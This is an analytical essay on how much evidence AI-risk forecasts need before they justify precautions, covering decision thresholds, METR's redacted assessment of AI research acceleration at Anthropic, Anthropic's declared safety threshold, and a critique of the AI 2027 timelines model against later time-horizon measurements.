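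The philosopher William James, in *The Will to Believe* (1896), answered Clifford in defence of religious faith. He called a choice between two beliefs a genuine option if it is living (both seem possible to the person choosing), forced (there is no third course) and momentous (the stakes are high and the chance may not come again). James argued that when evidence cannot settle a genuine option, people may and must let their hopes and fears settle it, because leaving the question open is also a decision and carries "the same risk of losing the truth". Most scientific questions are different because scientists can wait, and a chemist who spends a year on a hypothesis that fails has lost only time.

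A government deciding whether to restrict AI faces a momentous choice, and a forced one if the technology moves fast enough. But James permits belief without sufficient evidence only on questions that evidence by its nature cannot decide, and evidence about AI is accumulating. He was also writing about whether to believe something, whereas a forecaster can give a disaster a 3% chance, and a government can take precautions against it, without either believing it will happen.

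### Belief, acceptance and the cost of error

Clifford had considered a similar separation. The shipowner might say that he is certain his ship is sound but still feels obliged to have it inspected. Clifford agreed that he should have it inspected, but denied that this made the belief harmless, because someone who already holds a strong belief can't investigate as fairly as someone in real doubt.

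Later philosophers distinguished believing a claim from accepting it, which means treating it as a premise when deciding what to do. In an example Michael Bratman gave in 1992, someone planning a house knows only a rough range for the cost. Because running out of money halfway would be terrible, they plan as if the cost will be at the top of the range, though they would bet on a lower figure. This is honest as long as they don't tell others that they expect to pay the higher amount.

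Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid such judgements. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner held that the evidence needed depends on how serious a mistake would be. People should be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

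Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should only report probabilities and let others decide whether to accept a hypothesis. The same batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough to give to monkeys but not to children, so a scientist who doesn't know how people will use it can't say whether the evidence is sufficient. Rudner had foreseen this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability accepts that the probability is right, and so must still decide when the evidence for that is good enough.

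Jeffrey's division of labour is still the better policy for AI forecasts, though Rudner was right that some judgement remains. Suppose a forecaster hesitates between 1% and 3% for a catastrophe and reports 3% because underestimating it would be worse. If an official then acts on a lower probability than usual because the stakes are so high, the two of them have counted the stakes twice. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that something like the forecaster's adjustment happens in forecasting contests, since the logarithmic score penalises putting a disaster's probability too low far more than putting it too high. Forecasters who keep the consequences of error out of their credences, or at least say where they have included them, let the official count the stakes once.

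### A threshold for acting

Suppose an official is considering a precaution against an event with probability p. Let C be the cost of taking the precaution needlessly, and let B be the net benefit of having taken it if the event comes. Compared with doing nothing, the expected value of acting is:

pB − (1 − p)C

This is greater than zero when p(C + B) is greater than C, so the official should act if:

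p > C / (C + B)

The student who was thinking of leaving her degree had a C of 1 and a B of 4, so her threshold was 1/5, or 20%. If C is 1 and B is 50, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 fall on opposite sides of that line. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, the precaution has an expected value of about −0.81, so the official should not take it. At the AI experts' 3%, its expected value is about +0.53. Neither group was unanimous. Narayanan and Kapoor report at AI as Normal Technology that a quarter of the AI experts put the risk at 0.25% or less, which would also make the precaution not worth taking. At least three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less.

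Other precautions have other thresholds:

| Benefit divided by cost (B/C) | Threshold | Act at 0.38%? | Act at 3%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | No | No |
| 50 | 2.0% | No | Yes |
| 500 | 0.2% | Yes | Yes |

The choice between the two medians matters only when B is between about 32 and 262 times C. An official who doesn't know which group to trust can still adopt precautions above that range and reject those below it. Within the range, the decision depends on which median the official uses, and the formula can't settle which one to use.

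The threshold also depends on a second forecast, of how well the precaution would work. If the disaster would cause a loss of L, and the precaution prevents a fraction r of such disasters, then B is rL − C and the threshold becomes C/(rL). In the example rL is 51, which could mean certain protection against a loss of 51 or a one-in-ten chance of preventing a loss of 510. If the precaution turns out to be half as effective as the official thought, the threshold rises to 3.9%, and even the AI experts' median is too low to justify it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting AI development would probably make matters worse, r is negative for such policies, and no probability of disaster would justify them.

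### High stakes and wild claims

As B grows, the threshold falls towards zero. If B is a billion times C, a probability of one in a billion is enough, and people who count every future generation may set B higher than that. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. They add that even someone who counts only the billions of people alive today would find a 1% risk large enough to justify drastic policies, including a halt to AI development. Karnofsky saw the same weakness in "modesty probabilities", since any sufficiently alarming story would qualify.

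James saw that the logic of Pascal's wager would equally support following the Mahdi, a redeemer whom many Muslims expect, if he wrote to James's audience promising them infinite happiness in return. James thought the letter would leave them unmoved because the hypothesis was dead for them. But he also said that whether a hypothesis is living or dead depends on the person considering it. An AI takeover is a living possibility to some people and absurd to others, so James's distinction can't be a test for public decisions.

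A better answer is that the formula leaves something out. A precaution against a disaster might also cause one. Let q be the probability that acting brings about a disaster as bad as the one it was meant to prevent. When p is small, acting is then worthwhile only if, roughly:

(p − q)B > C

A stranger who claims that the world will end unless you hand over your wallet may be telling the truth. But the world might also end because you did hand it over, and you have no reason to think the first possibility is more likely than the second. Higher stakes increase both the expected benefit and the expected harm of paying, so they don't give you a reason to pay. High stakes do lower the probability required to justify acting, but you still need evidence that acting is more likely to help than to harm, and a wild claim doesn't provide any.

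Extinction from AI is not a wild claim in this sense if the AI experts' median is anywhere near right. Slowing AI in one country might, for example, hand the lead to a more reckless developer elsewhere. If the chance that this ends in catastrophe is 0.4%, the precaution with a B of 50 still passes when p is 3%, though narrowly, since 0.026 × 50 is 1.3. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, p is less than q, and no increase in B would make the precaution pass. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody knows p or q well enough to compare them. That is a serious objection to any particular policy, and a supporter has to answer it with evidence about what the policy would do, because making the disaster sound worse doesn't address it.

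### What a government owes the people it restricts

The formula adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for a demanding standard is partly about who bears them. "Justification is essential to legitimacy of government and the exercise of power," they write in their essay at AI as Normal Technology, and they think a liberal state should not restrict people based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. John Rawls, the best-known modern defender of this idea, held that political power is legitimate only when citizens could reasonably be expected to accept the principles behind it.

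Their example is a rule against releasing AI models openly, so that anyone can download and modify them. The rule would burden the people and companies that benefit from open models, and the government would have to tell them why they should accept that. "A forecaster said 3%" is not an explanation they could examine or dispute. Someone who publishes odds on a horse race doesn't have to justify them, because people who distrust the odds needn't bet. The objection depends on people being unable to opt out of a law, so it does not extend to companies and other private users of forecasts.

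They also relax the standard for less drastic public policies, such as preparing for economic disruption, where they think it less important that the forecast satisfy every reasonable person. So they, too, let the standard depend on the use, but they ask for stronger support as the stakes rise, while people worried about extinction accept weaker support when the stakes are high. Each side is right about a different quantity in the formula. A more intrusive policy has a larger C, which raises the threshold, and a worse disaster has a larger B, which lowers it.

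A government that does nothing also leaves people exposed, without their consent, to whatever risk AI companies create. Reasonable people can reject the claim that AI is safe as easily as the claim that it is dangerous. Drug regulation offers one way to handle this disagreement. In most countries a manufacturer has to show that a drug is safe before selling it, and the regulator doesn't have to prove that it is harmful. Citizens who disagree about a particular drug can accept this rule if they agree on who should carry the burden of proof, even without agreeing on the probability of harm. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a clinical trial gives the manufacturer a way to meet its burden, whereas no trial could show that an AI system will never contribute to human extinction. Requiring proof that nobody can provide would amount to a ban, so the comparison with medicines works only for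 dangers that someone knows how to test for.

### Standards of proof in court

Ajeya Cotra's comparison of science with a court lends some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's caution, although she strongly disagrees with them about the danger itself. She accepts that strict rules of evidence sometimes lead courts to the wrong verdict, but she thinks the realistic alternative is a state with more freedom to punish people it finds inconvenient, not a court that is both quick and accurate. She also fears that looser norms would bring vaccine bans, and the formula could easily be used to justify one. An official who gives a 5% probability to an enormous hidden harm from a vaccine can enter the figures and obtain a ban. The arithmetic would be correct, so the only protection is a rule about where the 5% may come from.

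But courts apply different standards to different decisions. In American law, a police officer needs only reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly, but probable cause to search a house. A civil plaintiff has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, and a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Hearsay that a jury may not hear can still support a search warrant. The formula roughly explains these differences. In a civil case, a mistake in either direction is about equally bad, so the threshold is 50%. In the 18th century, the jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. That makes C ten times B, and the threshold 10/11, or about 91%.

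For AI, this approach would let governments act on weak evidence when the aim is to gather more. They could require companies to report on their research or admit inspectors. Restrictions that burden people heavily would have to wait for the inspectors' findings. This fits Cotra's hope that scientists can establish enough facts in time, because it would give them more facts to work with.

She fears that the strict stage will come too late. A court that acquits a guilty man can still convict the next one, but after an extinction nobody would be left to handle a later case. Graded standards reduce this danger only if investigators can work fast and see the relevant evidence, much of which belongs to the companies.

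### Evidence that outsiders could not see

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let an outside group, METR, examine its internal data. Chan and Huamani (2026) report for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR's researchers spent about 11 weeks analysing the data and also interviewed employees. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

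In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI doing part of the research. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this was to protect information that could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, and it listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss.

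The redactions affect some conclusions more than others. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that METR published one measurement of the doubling, taken from an internal version of an index that combines many capability tests. METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up are missing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the analysis of possible bottlenecks is missing too ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). These missing parts matter most for forecasting because progress that comes from buying more computing power will slow when the money runs out, while progress that comes from AI itself could lead to further progress.

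A competent sceptic can't be expected to be persuaded by evidence they aren't allowed to see, so for the public the central claim lacks rigorous justification. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Readers have something closer to warrant from practice, because a group with no payment at stake examined the evidence at length and reported a conclusion. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. That counts in the conclusion's favour on Clifford's grounds, since the investigators were not looking for proof of something they already believed.

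Whether this is enough depends on how it is used. A researcher planning the next two years can reasonably give METR's conclusion a lot of weight. Cotra, who works with METR's staff but had not seen the unredacted report, called it the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. Mowshowitz backs a proposal that Congress subpoena the evidence. A modest probability that METR is right would justify a subpoena, because the burden would be small compared with what legislators might learn. A law that slowed AI research would impose a much larger burden, and the people it restricted could not check the reasons for it from METR's published case. Closed hearings would only partly help, because legislators would learn the reasons but the public would not. Publishing everything might also do harm if Anthropic is right that the information would speed up its competitors, although a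 company also has commercial reasons to say so.

### A threshold met by expectation

Five days after METR's report, Anthropic acted on a forecast of its own. Its safety policy contains an early-warning threshold for the automation of AI research. One way to meet it is to have a model that could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost, which Anthropic says is not close. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the other way is for the company to "observe or expect" two years' worth of normal progress in a single year, with AI's contribution to research plausibly accounting for a substantial part of the increase.

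The observed figures were extremely close to the threshold. Anthropic reported in August that the acceleration was less than a factor of two, and METR calculated from the private version of that report that Anthropic's figures implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra, reading METR's newer assessment on 6 November, thought the company had crossed it by then.

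On 10 November Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier assessment was about a single model, while the filing was about where the company's research is heading.

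Anthropic had a good reason not to wait for observations, even though this looks like a mistake under a demanding standard, since nobody can validate an expectation about models that don't exist yet. By the time tests show faster progress, the research that caused it is already over. On 2 November the company had admitted that it noticed an earlier significant acceleration only after it had happened.

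Once Anthropic meets the threshold, its policy calls for recording critical development work, using AI to watch for dangerous behaviour by staff and AI systems, and testing more systematically whether its models are aligned. Much of this would be useful even if progress were slower than expected, so C is small. If the acceleration is real, the company would badly need those records, so B is large. A modest credence is therefore enough for Anthropic to accept, in Bratman's sense, that it has met the threshold.

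For the same reason, outsiders can learn less from the declaration than they might think. If a company takes a precaution whenever its credence passes 5%, the public can infer from the precaution only that the company's credence is above 5%. An investor or legislator who hears "threshold met" may think that progress has certainly doubled. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't name specific future models or give a size or date for the expected acceleration. METR saw forecasts about future models during its investigation but couldn't share them because of Anthropic's redactions.

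Narayanan and Kapoor's tolerance for private forecasts is hard to apply here. An investor who trusts a bad forecast mostly loses their own money. When an AI company decides whether its research is becoming dangerous, other people bear much of the risk, as the emigrants did when Clifford's shipowner, also a private businessman, decided his ship was seaworthy. Anthropic pays for its precautions, but everyone would share the loss if it took them too late, so a company weighing only its own interests would set the threshold too high. Competition raises the threshold further, because C is larger for a company that slows down while its rivals don't. The same forecast could therefore justify a precaution if every company takes it, but not if one company takes it alone. Anthropic's policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following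 alone.

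## Whether an unvalidated model counts as evidence

Some forecasters use computer models. The best-known example is the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, the scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Almost a million people visited the project's website in the first few weeks. Under titotal's norm, people should base decisions on a model only if it has a well-supported theory behind it or has been successfully checked against data, so nobody should have based decisions on this one. Enough time has now passed to check some of the model's assumptions against what happened.

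### What a time horizon measures

The model starts from METR's measurements of AI time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the AI completes at a given success rate. For its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR had both people and AI agents attempt 170 tasks in software engineering and research. It then fitted a curve to each AI's results, relating the AI's chance of success to the logarithm of the time a person needs. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through the chosen success rate.

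METR's figures for GPT-5 depend heavily on the success rate chosen. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes them as 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 25 minutes at 80%. Both figures refer to human working time, so they don't show how long GPT-5 can work unsupervised.

METR found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, and about twice as fast towards the end of that period. *AI 2027* used the 80% horizon because a company can't rely on an AI coder that fails half the time.

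### From a time horizon to a date

The forecasters wanted to know when the first "superhuman coder" would arrive, which titotal describes as an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. They began with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, the value for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each forecaster then chose the horizon at which an AI would count as a superhuman coder. Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half, and Eli Lifland chose ten years to allow for the limitations of METR's tasks.

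They gave roughly 40% probability to steady exponential growth from 15 minutes to the threshold, and roughly 40% to growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. They added a few months for the AI to become cheap enough, then shortened the total time on the assumption that better AI would speed up AI research. In a typical run, one day of research at the start yields as much progress as 1.1 days at the 2024 pace, and the speedup grows as the AI improves.

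The forecasters gave a range for most of these inputs, such as 2.5 to 9 months for the doubling time. The computer drew a value from each range, calculated a date, and repeated this many times to produce a distribution of dates.

The authors preferred a more elaborate method called "benchmarks and gaps". It starts at the date when AI matches the best human on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. It then extends the time horizon to a lower threshold of around 100 hours and adds their direct estimates of how long AI would take to overcome several further obstacles, such as the complexity of real software. Their central values are about 18 months for the time-horizon stage and about 24 for the remaining obstacles, so the shape of the time-horizon curve still affects the forecast.

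### A curve that reaches infinity

The authors described their faster-than-exponential growth in words, and titotal worked out the formula. Let T0 be the length of the first doubling and α the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. The doublings then take T0, T0(1 − α), T0(1 − α)² and so on, and the time needed for n of them is:

t = T0 × [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ] / α

Solving for n gives the number of doublings completed by time t:

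n = ln(1 − αt/T0) / ln(1 − α)

If H0 is the starting horizon, the horizon after n doublings is H0 × 2ⁿ, so:

H(t) = H0 (1 − αt/T0)^(ln 2/ln(1 − α))

With the authors' central values (H0 = 15 minutes, T0 = 4.5 months and α = 0.1), this becomes:

H(t) = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58), with t in months

As t approaches 45, the bracket approaches zero, and because the exponent is negative, the horizon grows without limit. Infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months because the doubling times, 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … months, add up to 4.5/0.1 = 45. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in January 2029, 45 months after April 2025. The formula gives no meaningful answer for any later date, and when titotal tried 2030, the result contained an imaginary number.

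The starting horizon has no effect on the 45 months, which depend only on T0 and α. An AI that could do only a nanosecond of human work in April 2025 would still reach an infinite horizon on the same date. When a Reddit user lowered the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation, the median date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in 2026.

The threshold also has surprisingly little effect. If a working month is 167 hours and a working year 2,000, Lifland's threshold is 80 times longer than Jurkovic's. The curve passes Jurkovic's after about 29 months and Lifland's less than eight months later. With a steady doubling time of 4.5 months, going from the first threshold to the second would take more than two years.

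titotal accepts that a formula can be useful over a short period even if it breaks down later, and the authors stop using this one at the threshold. But the curve's behavior before that point depends heavily on α, so the authors needed good evidence for the 10%. At 5% the horizon would become infinite after 90 months, and at 15% after 30.

### What titotal found

In the version titotal examined, the authors gave no range for α. They offered several reasons to expect doublings to get shorter. One was that companies now release models sooner after training them, but titotal pointed out that this would make recent progress look faster than it was. Another was the recent growth in time horizons, which could equally be a one-time gain or a new steady rate. The authors also mentioned that a superhuman AI might have an infinite horizon, but didn't endorse the argument.

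Their most substantial reason was that people seem to need fewer new skills to go from one-month to two-month tasks than from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal was sceptical, since an amateur can get through a week's job by following tutorials, but a year-long project requires years of experience.

Later work gives this argument little support. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, each doubling added roughly the same difficulty. AI systems may therefore have been crossing an unusually easy stretch when *AI 2027* estimated their doubling time. However, the argument is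 mostly about tasks lasting weeks or longer, and the measurements provide little evidence about those.

titotal also ran the formula for research speed-ups backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic had guessed that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30%. This part of the model mattered a great deal. In Lifland's version of the preferred method, removing the speed-ups delayed the median date by four years.

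The preferred method included fitting a curve to past scores on RE-Bench, but the simulation instead used dates that the forecasters had entered themselves. These differed considerably from the fitted dates.

The graph that most people saw didn't come from the model either. Its caption gave α as 15%, it showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15, and it left out the two earliest AI systems in METR's data. Readers used it to judge the forecast. Responding to tdo's report of 25 minutes for GPT-5, one commenter called that result strong evidence against *AI 2027*, because the graph showed four hours by the end of 2025. With the authors' central values, the formula gives only about one hour for that date, and about 28 minutes for August, when GPT-5 came out.

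### Six curves for the same data

To see how much the data could settle, titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's measurements, each with three adjustable numbers. The first curve had the same form as the authors' curve, and its best fit started at 9.5 minutes, with a first doubling time of 4.6 months and an α of 8.4%, close to the authors' guesses. So their curve, without the research speed-ups, was compatible with the data. But the second curve fitted about equally well, and it gave a horizon of a few months in 2030, by which time the first curve had reached infinity.

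titotal then drew six curves, each with a story about which data to trust and what would happen next:

| Assumption about growth | Passes Jurkovic's threshold | Passes Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s faster curve with research speed-ups, using Jurkovic's central values | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The fast growth of 2024–25 continues at a steady rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
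| Growth accelerates gradually, as in the second fitted curve | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at a horizon of 10 hours | Never | Never |

titotal endorses none of the six and doesn't consider them equally likely. Some ignore part of the data, and the 10-hour ceiling is arbitrary. The comparison doesn't show that every date is as good as any other, since five of the six curves pass both thresholds within about ten years. What it does show is that someone who already favours a particular date can find a respectable-looking curve that leads there.

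### The authors' reply

Lifland replied within hours for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo. They agreed that the published graph misrepresented the model, dropped the argument about release dates, and gave titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They also accepted that they should have explained more clearly both that their "exponential" growth became faster than exponential once research speed-ups were included and that they had adjusted the RE-Bench dates by judgement.

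They rejected titotal's main conclusion. Lifland argued that forecasters who model only what they have data for will leave out important influences, such as AI's effect on AI research. He also defended overriding a statistical fit when other knowledge contradicts it. He was right on this point, because titotal's unrestricted fit to the RE-Bench scores levelled off far below the scores of METR's own reference solutions, which proved that higher scores were possible.

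In the discussion that followed, Lifland acknowledged that much of the forecast depended on intuition. Many of the model's inputs had little empirical support, and he said that having so many freely chosen values was a reason to distrust the forecast. He had tried not to choose values that would confirm what he already believed, but thought he had probably done so to some extent. He considered adding a prominent disclaimer, but hesitated because some readers might then decide the model was useless.

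A revised model was already on the website when titotal's essay appeared. It gave α a range and moved the median dates for a superhuman coder to 2029 and 2030, with a 25 to 40% chance by the end of 2027. The forecasters had therefore moved their central date by about two years in a few months, mostly by changing the model. They released another model in December 2025. By February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. In November 2026, they and their colleagues again considered 2027 the likely date, this time for an automated researcher, a more demanding milestone.

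### Twenty months later

The table shows the time horizons that three growth assumptions imply for early December 2026, 20 months after publication, before adding any research speed-up. The original model covers only the 80% horizon. The last column applies the same growth assumptions to the 50% horizon, which METR put at about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Growth assumption | Total growth | 80% horizon, from 15 minutes | 50% horizon, from 1 hour |
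|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 48-fold | 12 hours | 48 hours |
| Steady doubling every 4.5 months | 22-fold | 5.4 hours | 22 hours |
| Steady doubling every 7 months | 7-fold | 1.8 hours | 7 hours |

The starting date is uncertain. titotal noticed that the code seemed to start from whatever day someone ran it, with the horizon still at 15 minutes. If the curve starts in late February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the fastest version gives about 17 hours rather than 12.

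METR also expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon rose only from 56 to 60 minutes, but GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR attributed the revised horizons mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, with a smaller effect from new testing software. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which made progress look faster, though the two trends covered slightly different sets of AI systems. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

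Even the larger set soon became too easy for the best AI systems. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had first estimated it at 14.5 hours. In March, METR (2026) explained that fixing a statistical mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and that the results were becoming more sensitive to statistical choices.

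The model's own measure is the 80% horizon. METR's first figure for Opus 4.6 on this measure was 63 minutes, in February 2026, about ten months after publication. For that date, the model's three growth assumptions gave 78, 70 and 40 minutes. Progress was ahead of the seven-month trend, which gave 40 minutes, but slightly behind the other two.

On 20 November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), to which Jurkovic contributed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the best systems can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly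 every 3.6 months. Faisal doesn't give the success rate. If it is 50%, the rate METR usually uses for its headline figures, the horizon is about 40 hours, which is fairly close to the fastest curve's 48 hours and far above the seven hours of METR's older trend.

The result at 80% is much less clear. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon, and Opus 4.6's was about 14 times by METR's first figures. If the ratio for the newest systems lies between these, 40 hours at 50% corresponds to between 3 and 7 hours at 80%, which would fit the steady 4.5-month doubling best. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses an estimate based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. It puts the best system's 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September, more than double what the fastest curve gives for December. These rough estimates of the quantity being forecast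 differ by a factor of up to about nine.

The growth rate of the time horizon is easier to measure than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans, including tasks that nobody had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the estimates were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as individuals typically differ from one another, the horizons could be 2.3 times too high or too low. Such an error would partly cancel out in a comparison between 2025 and 2026 if the tasks were similar, but METR has changed them twice since the starting value was taken.

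### The authors' own grades

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened and concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they raised this estimate to about 75%. At 75%, the first 20 months would bring the world to where the scenario put it after 15 months, in July 2026.

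The overall grade combines very different results. The authors had predicted that AI would score 85% on a well-known coding test by mid-2025, up from 72%, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. AI was speeding up research less than they had expected. February's grade would have risen to 75% if the authors had averaged the individual predictions instead of the categories, but they considered that a worse measure.

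For time horizons, the grade depended on which curve counted as the prediction. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run, chosen to match the scenario's speed, of the April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the erroneous published graph. The authors reported both figures and put their predictions and results in a public spreadsheet, so readers don't have to accept their choice of curve.

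The version of the model with central values for everything, including research speed-ups, did worse. By titotal's calculation from Jurkovic's values, its faster curve should have passed a month and a half of human work by mid-2026, but even Naam's high estimate for September is about a tenth of that. The mechanism behind the speed-ups has more support now than in February, since METR thinks AI probably drove much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. But EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence, and METR's finding doesn't validate the model's formula for how the speed-up grows.

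### Benchmarks and real work

Naam objects that the time horizons themselves are misleading, because METR's tasks are much tidier than real work. Naam compares these horizons with data on how AI performs on research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. In Faisal's summary, the 80% horizons on those research tasks are about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates derived from METR's plot for the same AI systems are 33 and 41 times longer, and those in the original *AI 2027* scenario are more than 110 times longer.

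Other tests gave similar results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong of Epoch AI reports that none of the six leading models she tried on the organisation's own work met the standard it expects of employees. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, but METR's staff didn't consider any of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. However, METR's early results on judgement are limited because it has only a few such tasks.

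Naam's figures may exaggerate the gap. Naam discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. An 80% horizon is very sensitive to this, because if a fifth of the tasks at every length can't be done, no AI can succeed more than 80% of the time. METR removes faulty tasks from its tests, while employees may give an AI tasks that are badly described or have no solution. But a company that wants to automate its research needs AI that can cope with such tasks, at least by recognising when they are impossible.

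Lifland partly anticipated the problem when he chose a threshold of ten years. If real-work horizons are a fortieth as long as METR's, ten years on METR's tasks corresponds to three months of real work, which is not an absurd requirement for a superhuman coder. A constant gap of that size would delay the forecast without overturning it, since horizons that double every 3.6 months grow by a factor of 40 in about 19 months.

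Naam thinks the gap is widening, which would be a more serious problem for the forecast. OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* would suggest. Four months of data from one company can't establish a long-run rate, but if the pattern continues, a model that correctly predicts METR's measurements could still be badly wrong about when AI will replace researchers.

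### What a roughly right result shows

On the 50% horizon, the measure most favourable to the forecast, its fastest curve came close. But a steady doubling time of 3.6 months would have produced 47-fold growth in 20 months, almost the same as the curve's 48-fold. The result is therefore about equally probable under both assumptions (a likelihood ratio close to 1), and someone who doubted that doublings get shorter has no reason to change their mind. The result does count heavily against the seven-month doubling time, which would have produced only sevenfold growth.

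The evidence supports fast growth, which people could have predicted without the unusual curve. The third of titotal's six curves continues the growth rate of 2024–25, and so far it has done at least as well as the more complicated model. Predictions from the unusual curve and from steady growth will soon diverge. Under the unusual curve, the doubling time should already have fallen to 2.5 months, and the 80% horizon would reach about 344 hours by October 2027. A steady doubling time of 3.6 months would give about 81 hours. METR should be able to tell these apart if it has enough long tasks by then.

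A forecast can also be right because its errors cancel. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that time horizons were on pace with their forecast even though AI was helping research less than they had expected. In their model, that help is part of what makes time horizons grow, so unless the measurements were wrong, something else must have been growing faster than they had assumed.

The model's ranges were also so wide that it could hardly have failed. Its doubling times ranged from 2.5 to 9 months, which lead to 80% horizons of 64 hours and 70 minutes respectively after 20 months. Nearly every outcome that people seriously expected in 2025 lies between these horizons. Wide ranges were an honest way to express uncertainty, but a forecaster earns little credit when the result falls inside them.

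### What the model adds to its inputs

A model can't supply evidence about AI that nobody put into it. METR's measurements were evidence in April 2025, and they justified taking rapid progress seriously. The 10% and the ten-year threshold were the opinions of Lifland and his colleagues. These opinions deserve the same weight they would have without the model, which may be considerable, since the forecasters have studied the subject closely. Running the simulation thousands of times shows what the opinions imply when combined, but it doesn't make them better supported.

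Working out what a model's assumptions imply can still change what a reasonable person believes. Someone may hold several opinions without noticing that together they make an early date likely, or unlikely. Kokotajlo moved his own forecast to 2028 largely because of the model, so it did more than support a conclusion he had already reached. A reader who shares the model's assumptions has the same reason to accept what they imply.

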